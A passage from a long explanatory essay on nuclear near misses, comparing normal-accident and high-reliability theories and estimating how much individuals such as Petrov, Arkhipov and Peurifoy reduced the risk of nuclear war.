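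The abolition of the AEC cannot fully explain the delay, because the agency still existed when Graves sat through the first briefing and did nothing. Sandia's managers had turned the plan down before he heard it, and the armed services had held most of the weapons since the end of the 1950s. A stronger agency might have shortened the delay by getting the warning to a cabinet secretary sooner. But Watkins ran the supposedly weaker department, and he helped take the W69 off alert within about a year of hearing about it.

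### Would it have happened without Peurifoy?

Peurifoy was not the first person at Sandia to campaign for safer designs. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California branch, was arguing for reform by 1965, but managers withdrew his first paper and told him to support his views with specific cases. He rewrote it, but Peurifoy, then a department manager, declined to approve it for publication. Brumleve was also persistent, but he needed his manager's consent even to publish a report, whereas Peurifoy was later in a position to delay a bomb.

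A team developed the safety devices, and Walske's standards would have pushed designers towards something similar. Without Peurifoy, new weapons would probably still have become safer, but more slowly and with more exceptions. His refusal to sign made it hard to drop the devices when a project ran short of money.

If Peurifoy had given up, the W69 would still have come off alert about 15 months later, in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off alert as the Cold War ended. If the government had followed Fowler's advice in 1974, those weapons would have spent far less time on alert, and the bomber that burned at Grand Forks might not have been carrying any. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy, who had always worked within official channels, wished he had been braver.

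## Can an organisation be designed so that safety does not depend on individual judgement?

An organisation can make any one person's judgement matter much less, mainly by leaving time to correct mistakes and by letting many people stop an operation. Bob Peurifoy could hold up an unsafe new bomb because the rules required his signature, but he had no such power over the old ones. Nobody has found a way to do without judgement altogether, and nuclear forces are an especially hard case because they have to be ready to act within minutes. Sociologists who study dangerous technologies have argued since the 1980s about how far rules, training and equipment can make up for human error.

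### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a small fault grew into a partial meltdown while the operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces such disasters to two system properties. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts have little slack between them, so trouble in one spreads quickly to the others.

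*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the faulty NORAD chip of June 1980 as an example of complexity. The system was also tightly coupled, since bomber crews were starting their engines within two minutes.

According to Perrow's normal accident theory, small failures in a system with both properties will eventually combine into a disaster that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. By "normal" he meant inevitable, even if rare, and he compared these accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

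Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them.

Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in control. When a complex system behaves strangely, the people closest to it have the best chance of working out why, so they need freedom to investigate and improvise. But a tightly coupled system leaves little time to improvise, and a local fix can do damage elsewhere before anyone notices, so operators need to follow a plan worked out centrally in advance. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local discretion and central control at the same time, and Perrow did not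 think an organisation could provide both. The captain of B-59 was in roughly this position. Only the men on board could judge what the explosions and searchlights meant, but both superpowers would have suffered the consequences if the crew judged wrongly.

Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies. In his Montreal Review essay *Normal Accidents*, he repeated his 1984 view that these included existing nuclear power plants, because nobody could break them up into smaller, more independent units.

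### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, worked with colleagues to study organisations that do very dangerous work every day and hardly ever have a disaster. They called these high-reliability organisations. The ones they studied were air traffic control, power grids, nuclear power plants and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

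*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft carriers land planes. The plane's hook catches a cable, and machinery below deck absorbs the force. Sailors set each of four machines by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, while one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings and react at once to anything unexpected. By April 1987, crews on the USS *Enterprise* had made about a million settings over 250,000 landings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced deck officers and chiefs thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

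An aircraft carrier has a strict formal hierarchy, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever is best placed to see a problem. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flying immediately if something is wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong, and they often praise a correct decision in public.

Almost the entire crew of an aircraft carrier changes every forty months or so. Rochlin and colleagues thought that this turnover helped safety, despite its apparent danger, because newcomers kept questioning routines and nearly everyone on board was teaching someone else. But this method needs a lot of time at sea. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the risks to its crew visibly rose.

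Later researchers in this tradition stressed the reporting of mistakes. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their finding that high-reliability organisations study near misses closely and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, wants AI deployed only in organisations that can reach this standard.

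Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the US Navy's figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not rates, and the Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing aids over the period, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to the culture on board.

### Were the carriers an easy case?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the MIT safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued that the Berkeley group had studied the wrong systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which gives them time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good safety records support Perrow's theory.

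This criticism is stronger for air traffic control than for carriers. Rochlin and colleagues themselves noted that controllers stay well away from their limits, but described flight decks where events moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior.

Dulac and colleagues also noticed that a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. An unnecessary stop usually does little harm. An officer at a missile warning desk has no safe choice, because rejecting a real warning could be as disastrous as believing a false one. The carriers are therefore a better model for the people who turn launch keys, whose refusal cannot start a war, than for the people who interpret the warnings.

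The engineers' other main complaint was that the Berkeley group confused reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but a system can fail even when every part is reliable. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered a vibration from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines, although the legs and the software both worked as designed. People can also be reliable and unsafe. Operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident by following their training. If Stanislav Petrov broke his instructions in 1983, he was unreliable in this sense but acted safely. Dulac and colleagues observed that organisations tend to praise operators who break the rules and succeed, and punish those who break them and fail, although both may have used the same kind of judgement.

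These studies may also describe only part of an organisation. *Organizing for Reliability* says the original researchers looked at units such as flight operations, which did not necessarily represent the larger organisations around them. The American warning system was similarly split between its quick duty officers and the slow commands that bought their computers.

### Sagan's test

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared both theories with the record of American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because these forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and they had never started a war by mistake. Robertson's review of the book lists the main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, the NORAD warning system and the Thule bomber crash, with a 1973 nuclear alert as a check on whether the military had learned from earlier errors.

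During the Cuban crisis, precautions created new dangers. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. The interceptors could only attack other aircraft, although Robertson writes that the incident nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba. A more realistic danger was that the pilots would mistake an American bomber for a Soviet one.

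On 26 October, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of an Atlas missile from Vandenberg in California, although it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. A Soviet observer could easily have misread the launch. Two days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they found out the warning was false when nothing exploded.

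Each of these incidents ended harmlessly, and a high-reliability theorist could credit that to the officer on the runway and the people who waited for more evidence. But the repetition of the New Jersey error suggests that the organisation did not learn well. Seventeen years later, test data again appeared as a real attack, this time on NORAD's main screens.

### The bomber over Thule

The crash at Thule, in north-west Greenland, is the clearest example of a safeguard that could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. The United States had a large radar there to give early warning of Soviet missiles. If it went silent, officers at NORAD would need to know whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it or a cable had failed. From 1961, Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 circling nearby so that its crew could check. The bomber was also on airborne alert and carried four hydrogen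 bombs.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to end the airborne alert in 1966, which would have saved $123 million a year. After the military resisted, he accepted a compromise of four bombers a day. *Thule 1968*, on the aviation website MiGFlug, says Strategic Air Command kept one of the four bombers watching Thule without telling civilian officials, because it had decided they did not need to know.

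On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire. Smoke filled the cabin, the plane lost electrical power, and the crew bailed out over the air base. The empty bomber flew on, turned and hit the sea ice about seven miles west of the base. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

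NORAD had three ways of telling whether an attack had hit Thule: the signal from the radar, the bomber's crew, and sensors that would report the flash of a nuclear explosion. If the plane had crashed into the radar, the radar and the crew would have gone silent at the same time. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the sensors would have correctly reported it, and officers in Colorado would have seen what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack. One fire could have defeated all three checks, because the radar and the crew were in the same place and the sensors could not distinguish an American bomb from a Soviet one.

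A nuclear war would still have been unlikely. The plane missed the radar, and a nuclear explosion would have required a further failure inside a bomb. The crew had radioed that they were in trouble, and radars in Alaska and Britain would have shown no missiles. The United States also had no launch-on-warning option until the late 1970s. But the Thule accident shows a weakness in the policy of waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, which was the most reassuring safeguard of the Cold War. The policy gives much less protection if one of the country's own bombs goes off by accident.

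The Thule crash is strong evidence against relying on backups. It is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable, because someone who asked what would happen if this particular plane crashed could have spotted the problem in an afternoon, and the Air Force could have fixed it just by sending an unarmed plane. The remaining question is why nobody with the power to change the flights did so.

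### Why organisations fail to learn

Sagan argued that people often have good reasons not to learn. In his comparison of the two theories, which Borrie reproduces, high-reliability theorists expect organisations to improve by trial and error, while normal accident theorists expect people to deny responsibility, report incidents badly and rewrite history.

Fear of blame keeps information from reaching the people who could use it. It may be why the Soviet submarine commanders left the confrontation on B-59 out of their report. Secrecy has a similar effect even when nobody is trying to hide a mistake. Sandia's safety engineers worked without the Pentagon's list of weapons accidents, and officials who never heard about the flights over Thule could not ask whether those flights were wise.

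People also have goals besides safety. The Titan II missile that exploded at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980 was part of an ageing force. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons, and, as Borrie notes, the United States kept its Titan IIs partly as bargaining chips for arms talks with the Soviet Union.

Accidents can overcome this resistance, but it may take several. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the Pentagon stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock only after the Thule crash, which came seven years after the Goldsboro crash and two years after another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons collided with a tanker over Spain.

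None of these obstacles comes from complexity or tight coupling. The Navy removed one of them on its flight decks by not punishing sailors who stop a landing by mistake, so a determined organisation can probably do something about the others. Sagan was less hopeful. He wanted anyone who believed nuclear weapons could stay safe indefinitely to prove it without relying on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

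### Can Perrow's theory be wrong?

Normal accident theory is hard to refute because it does not predict how often accidents will happen, so a long safe period does not count against it. If a complex system has an excellent record, a defender of the theory can reclassify it as loosely coupled. A disaster does not necessarily support the theory either. Rochlin and colleagues listed Chernobyl among four disasters that met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow later wrote in The Montreal Review that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone is trying hard to be safe. The theory is hard to test by counting disasters if experts cannot agree on which ones it covers.

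The rival theory, high-reliability theory, has much the same problem. Roberts defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues objected that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. An organisation that has a catastrophe can also stop being counted as high-reliability.

Sagan partly avoids this difficulty by studying near misses. If organisations learn well, the same dangerous mistakes should become rarer, and historians can check whether they did. The American record up to 1980 supports the pessimists, though near misses cannot show that a catastrophe was bound to follow.

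Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow's conclusion was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system, put more slack between its parts or install devices that block dangerous actions, such as Sandia's strong links.

Nuclear commanders have less freedom to add slack because, as Borrie argues, deterrence needs tightly coupled forces. The Soviet policy of waiting for explosions suggests that they still have some freedom, if Pavel Podvig has reconstructed the policy correctly.

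### The officer who asked about the president

Organisations also decide whose judgement matters. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering had assumed that checks would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

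The Air Force removed Hering from the course and, after about two years of appeals, discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering said his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. General Russell Dougherty also said that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key, which Hering denied. Ron Rosenbaum told Hering's story in Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011).

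The Air Force had a serious argument against letting crews judge orders for themselves. Launch codes let a crew confirm that an order is authentic, but two officers underground have no good way to assess the president's state of mind in a few minutes. If crews applied their own tests, a lawful order might not be carried out in a real war, and an enemy who knew this might be less afraid to attack. The Air Force wanted to be certain in advance that crews would obey. Steve Jonak, another trainee whom it removed from missile school, told his students' newspaper that recruits had to sign a promise to launch if they received a valid order from the president (The Kirkwood Call, *They did what*, 2011).

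Hering's refusal to fire would have made little difference on its own, since stopping a launch would have required four of a squadron's five crews to refuse. But a policy of removing people who express doubts affects every crew, so it makes four refusals much less likely. The policy also offers poor protection against an unauthorised launch. Bruce Blair, who did serve as a missile officer, told Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch well over a hundred missiles without permission.

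The Air Force had tried to keep safety from depending on the opinions of junior officers. It largely succeeded, but safety then depended more on the president. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, reportedly shared Hering's worry and sent word that anyone who received an unusual presidential order should check with him first. Schlesinger had no formal veto, so this safeguard depended on others being willing to follow an informal instruction. The president's authority remains much the same. Beyond Nuclear International's *Madmen and the bomb* (2026) quotes a campaign's warning that nobody can countermand a legal launch order. A crew would still face Hering's problem of knowing whether the order is legal.

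### Three ways to make B-59 safer

Supporters of these theories would probably have changed different things about the Soviet submarine B-59. Perrow's approach would have been to remove its nuclear torpedo. The Soviet navy would have lost a weapon it wanted, but nobody on board would have needed good judgement to prevent a nuclear explosion.

High-reliability researchers would have wanted the crew drilled in recognising American signals, and every man given a duty to stop a firing, with no punishment for being wrong. This would have been a big change for a navy whose captains feared getting into trouble for surfacing. Safety would still have depended on someone speaking up, but not on Vasili Arkhipov happening to be on board.

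An engineer who agreed with Leveson might have fitted the torpedo with a lock that needed a code from Moscow. Savitsky could then have lost his temper with little danger. Whoever controlled the code would have made the decision, and that was probably Khrushchev, who was desperate to avoid a war. The lock would have offered much less protection if the leader in Moscow had been reckless.

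## How much of the credit belongs to individuals?

Most of the officers popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war probably changed the chance of war by a few percentage points at most, because several other people or devices would also have had to fail for a war to start. Vasili Arkhipov, on the submarine B-59, may have made a much larger difference to the chance of a nuclear explosion. The evidence supports a rough ranking of the cases, but not exact shares of credit.

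### Counting the barriers behind a person

The chance that a person's error leads to catastrophe is the product of the failure chances of the barriers behind that person. In the invented case of the duty officer, three independent barriers reduced that chance from certainty to one in a thousand.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied this kind of arithmetic to false alarms in the United States and Russia. They multiplied the yearly rate of false alarms by three probabilities: that a missile display conference leads to a threat assessment conference, that this leads to a missile attack conference with the president, and that the president then launches.

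American records contain little information about the later steps. At least seven threat assessment conferences were held between January 1978 and June 1980, and none led to a missile attack conference. If half of such conferences normally did, the chance of seven in a row not doing so would be about 0.8 per cent. If a quarter did, the chance would be about 13 per cent. There are no data on the last step, because none of the alarms reached it.

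A crisis can weaken every barrier at once. Suppose that each of the three fails one time in ten in calm periods but one time in two during a crisis, when officers, generals and leaders all half expect an attack. If one alarm in twenty comes during a crisis, the average chance that an alarm gets past all three is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125, or about seven in a thousand. That is seven times the chance in calm periods, and alarms during crises account for almost 90 per cent of the risk. An analyst who studied each barrier separately would find that it fails 12 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the three averages gives less than two in a thousand, which misses most of the risk.

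Crises can also produce more alarms. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute working paper, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out that armed forces often hold more exercises when tensions are high, and that the other side can mistake an exercise for an attack.

A barrier to accidental nuclear war can depend on political calm. In 1960 a new American warning system identified the rising moon as a Soviet missile launch with "99.9 percent certainty". NORAD rejected the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations. During the Cuban missile crisis two years later, an officer who judged an alarm by the political situation would have had more reason to believe it.

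### Where the nuclear cases fall

The table applies the same multiplication to five cases. The failure chances are guesses, with ranges wide enough to cover much of the disagreement about each case. The last column gives the chance that the opposite decision would have led to disaster.

| Person | What else would have had to fail | Guessed chance of each failure | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
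| One officer at an American command post, 1979–80 | Officers at the other posts; the senior conference; the president's caution | 1–10% each | Nuclear war: 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Gervase Cowell, 1962 | The ambassador's doubts; other intelligence; two governments' reluctance to strike first | 50–100%; 1–10%; 0.1–1% | Nuclear war: 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Leonard Perroots, 1983 | General Minter's judgement; Soviet recognition that the alert was a precaution; Soviet reluctance to strike first | 50–100%; 1–10%; 1–20% | Nuclear war: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 |
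| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | The officers above him; the radars; the wait for explosions | 10–50%; 10–50%; 1–10% | Nuclear war: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40 |
| Vasili Arkhipov, 1962 | Captain Savitsky's second thoughts; the other men on board | 20–70%; 25–70% | Nuclear explosion: 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 |

Arkhipov's figure is the chance of a nuclear explosion at sea, which might not have led to a wider war. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by the engineer Martin Hellman, who assumed that the first use of a nuclear weapon in a crisis like the Cuban one would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of growing into full-scale war. On that assumption, the chance of a full-scale war falls to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 4. Arkhipov probably did more than Petrov to prevent a nuclear war, but this is not certain because the low end of his range is below the high end of Petrov's.

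The ranges are calculated as if the barriers were independent, which may make the system look safer than it was. If the officers above Petrov would have taken his word, only the radars and the wait for explosions would have remained as barriers, and his range would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. Petrov's own contribution is smaller if other officers would have made the same decision. If only one officer in ten would have confirmed the alarm in his place, having him on duty reduced the risk by only a tenth of the figure in the table.

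Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer, helped make one barrier less likely to fail in every new American weapon. The benefit depends on how many accidents those weapons have. He is not in the table because he did not stop any particular accident.

### Why the shares do not add up

When two barriers both work and either would have prevented the disaster alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither seems to deserve any credit. If we instead credit each barrier because it would have been enough alone, each gets 100 per cent, which adds up to 200 per cent.

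The same thing happens with probabilities. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten reduce the chance of catastrophe from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Removing one barrier raises the chance to 1 per cent, so each seems to be worth 0.9 percentage points, and the three add up to 2.7. But one barrier alone would have cut the chance from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, which makes each worth 90 points, and the three add up to 270. Both calculations are correct, but neither total matches the 99.9 points by which the three barriers together reduced the chance of catastrophe.

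The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging what each barrier contributes over every possible order of adding them. In this example, each barrier gets a third. The method divides a total fairly, but it does not predict what would have happened if one barrier had been missing.

During the NORAD alarm of 3 June 1980, officers at several command posts separately recognised that the data were wrong. Each was able to identify the error, but because others also did, no single officer was necessary.

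### When discretion causes the danger

An officer who is free to stop a disaster may also be free to start one. Suppose that any of *n* people can start a disaster and that each independently does so by mistake with probability *p*. The risk that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.6 per cent for ten people at 1 per cent each. If all *n* must agree, the risk is *p*ⁿ, which is one in 10,000 for two people and practically zero for ten. But if all ten trust the same false report, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring them to agree gives little protection.

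Many real rules are somewhere in between. In an American missile squadron, two of the five crews are enough to launch. If each crew had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning its keys wrongly, and there were no other safeguards, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about one in 1,000. It would be about one in 20 if any crew could launch alone. The same rule makes refusals unlikely to stop a launch. If each crew had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing a reckless order, the chance of getting the four refusals needed to stop it would be less than one in 2,000.

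When leaders delegate launch authority, they increase the number of people who can start a war. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the RAND Corporation around 1960, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that President Eisenhower had secretly allowed regional commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they could not reach Washington. The commander in the Pacific had passed similar authority to his subordinates. Commanders were most likely to lose contact in a crisis, when they would be quickest to believe that a war had begun.

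People have also prepared nuclear weapons when no one had delegated that decision to them. Baum and colleagues report that in 1967, as Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, Israeli teams assembled nuclear components into makeshift bombs, apparently without specific orders from military or political leaders.

### The unilateralist's curse

The risk remains even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each person takes it if they think it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, and one overly optimistic person is enough for the step to go ahead, so the group acts too often even though its members are unbiased on average. Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

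In their model, a harmful step has a true value of −1, and people's estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly think the step worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. In a real example from 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

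Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less willing to act alone when several of them could each take the same step. They can follow it by sharing what they know, voting, following existing laws, or requiring stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

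When any member of a group can block a step, the person most pessimistic about that step decides, and the group acts too rarely. A military in which any officer could dismiss a warning would therefore be more likely to ignore a real attack. The American and Soviet systems produced many false warnings of nuclear attack and no true ones, so ignoring a real attack would have been the better mistake to risk, although a government that relies on the threat of retaliation might disagree.

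The principle would have restrained Savitsky, who was ready to act on his own reading of the situation, rather than Arkhipov. Dissenters who took action are harder cases. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so the principle seems to imply that Ellsberg should not have done it. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that it was unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

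This objection is serious for leaks and scientific discoveries, where a lone dissenter may be right. It is much weaker for a nuclear launch based on a false alarm, which would have no comparable benefit.

### How much can lists of near misses prove?

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, Tertrais reviewed 49 alleged crises and technical incidents, and Lewis and colleagues chose 13 cases for Chatham House. A longer list does not show that the world came closer to war. Baum and colleagues did not try to judge how close any incident came to war, because experts disagree about this.

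No nuclear war followed these incidents, which limits how dangerous they can have been on average. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, the world would have got through all of them about one time in four. If each of Tertrais's 49 cases had carried the same risk, the chance of getting through them all would have been less than 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk each, it would have been 61 per cent. The peaceful outcome is therefore strong evidence against dozens of very close calls, but we cannot tell from it whether each incident carried a small risk or none. Tertrais's view that the incidents were far from war has to rest on the details of each case.

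The record is also subject to survivorship bias. A large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to compile lists of near misses, so anyone who can study the record will find that no such war has happened. Baum and colleagues take this as a reason to think that the true risk is higher than the record suggests. But the argument applies mainly to the largest wars, because historians would still be at work after a single nuclear explosion at sea. The fact that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is therefore informative.

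Secrecy distorts the lists too. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of others, because the United States is relatively open and researchers have studied it closely. All three weapons accidents in their dataset involved American weapons, though the Soviet Union also had tens of thousands of warheads. Discovering more incidents would not necessarily mean that the past was more dangerous, because if there were really 500 false alarms and no war, the average false alarm was probably less dangerous than a list of 50 would suggest. Discovering incidents that came much closer to war than the known ones would be stronger evidence of past danger.

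The 60-incident dataset also has errors and gaps. It lists no accident that could have caused a nuclear explosion on foreign soil, although a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker over Spain in 1966, and it classifies the Thule crash in Greenland as an accident on home soil. The accompanying paper says that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons in response to the Norwegian rocket in 1995, a claim that Pavel Podvig's more recent research does not support. The dataset is more useful for identifying how a nuclear war could start than for measuring how close one came.

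It also shows that the best-known stories cover only part of the danger. Twenty-nine of the 60 entries involve deliberate escalation, such as a leader threatening or considering a nuclear attack during a war or crisis. In these cases, the judgement that mattered most was often that of a president or prime minister. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for instance, Israel's defence minister reportedly proposed demonstrating the country's nuclear capability, and Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected the plan.

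### The appeal of a hero

Stories about brave officers are easier to tell than stories about procedures. Arms Control Wonk (2019) credited Petrov, Arkhipov and people like them with a "sense of human connectedness" that deterrence theory and diplomacy could not explain. Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction, although the post says he chose not to notify them. His reasons for doubting the alarm were also more technical than the post suggests.

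People tend to collect these stories in a way that favours lone heroes. A writer looking for the person who saved the world will find someone who made a visible decision shortly before a danger passed. Nobody knows the names of the officers at about 29 Soviet command centres who ignored a false alert order in the mid-1970s. The sailors who made hand grenades sound more alarming to B-59's crew also used their discretion, but few people remember them.

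Coincidence can make leaders look important even in large datasets. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) tested this with American mayors by keeping the length of each mayor's term but shuffling the order in which each city's mayors had served. The shuffled terms could not reflect anything the mayors had done, but in a standard statistical model, who was in office still appeared to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment, because cities differ and their economies change slowly. The mayors' real order explained no more of the variation than would be expected by chance.

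### What happens when a leader dies?

To find out whether individuals matter, researchers need cases in which one person replaces another for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used the deaths of national leaders. Leaders are often voted out or overthrown because the economy is doing badly, but the timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash is more or less random.

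The two economists gathered data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. They found 57 who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents and whose countries had enough data to measure economic growth. They left out assassinations, which might have had political or economic causes. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some successors would be better for growth and some worse, so they tested whether growth changed by an unusual amount in either direction.

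Jones and Olken's "Do Leaders Matter?" found that economic growth changed after national leaders died in office. It estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Repeating the test with false dates five or six years before the deaths showed no effect. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death in 1976, though no single case can prove that the leader caused the change.

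Jones and Olken concluded that individual leaders matter most where institutional constraints on them are weakest. The effect was larger among the 29 autocrats, at about 2.1 percentage points a year, and they could not detect one among the 22 democratic leaders. It was especially clear for autocrats who ruled without political parties, although there were only nine of them.

A later study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), compared successful and failed assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004, since the difference is often a matter of luck. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy the year after an assassin killed an autocrat than the year after an attempt failed. This supports the idea that chance events involving one person can change a country's institutions.

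Berry and Fowler questioned parts of the 2005 study, noting that 57 deaths is a small sample and that a sudden death may disrupt an economy whoever the successor is. Jones and Olken had partly addressed the second problem by also leaving out one or two years after each death, and most of their results held up. Berry and Fowler's own method, which used all leaders and not just those who died, also found that leaders have larger effects in autocracies than in democracies. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, but clear evidence that sports coaches affect their teams' results.

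According to Berry and Fowler, William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated that leaders account for at least as much of the variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. They also found, in *Leader Value Added* (2020), that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. It is easier to show that leaders matter in general than that a particular leader did, and historians of near misses have the same difficulty with far less data.

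These studies measure changes over years, whereas a nuclear alarm is over in minutes. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders' deaths, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed an effect. Their finding that leaders matter less when institutions constrain them probably applies to nuclear weapons too. But a democratic leader who has to bargain with a legislature over the economy may, like the American president, have almost no formal constraint on a nuclear launch. The weak effect of democratic leaders on growth is therefore little evidence that they would have little influence in a nuclear crisis.

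Berry and Fowler also explain why replacing one person with another may change little even if the job is important. If an organisation selects its leaders carefully, they may all perform about equally well, even though a randomly chosen person would do much worse. The same could be true of warning officers. If Petrov's colleagues would also have rejected the alarm, he was replaceable, but only because the military had trained several people to make that decision well.

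### What estimate is justified?

Baum and colleagues did not calculate a probability of nuclear war from their model because they thought the answer would depend too much on guesswork. Hellman's earlier model shows why. From history, he estimated that events capable of starting a Cuban-style crisis occur 0.06 times a year and that a third of them lead to such a crisis. He then had to guess the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war. He put each at 10 to 50 per cent, which gives a yearly risk of between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, or between 1 and 22 per cent over 50 years. The first two figures are uncertain too, since Hellman based them on only three events.

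A chapter on estimating the likelihood of nuclear use, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recommends combining methods because no single one is a "silver bullet". But even with combined methods, researchers could not calculate an individual's share of the credit without knowing what a replacement would have done, and the historical record rarely shows this.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify an overall percentage for how much credit belongs to individuals. Petrov's decision probably changed the risk of war by less than five percentage points, while Arkhipov's intervention could have changed the risk of a nuclear explosion by tens of percentage points. More precise estimates would mostly reflect the assumptions behind them. Historians could narrow Petrov's range by finding the written instructions for his post, and Arkhipov's by finding reliable evidence of what Savitsky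 was allowed to do with the torpedo.

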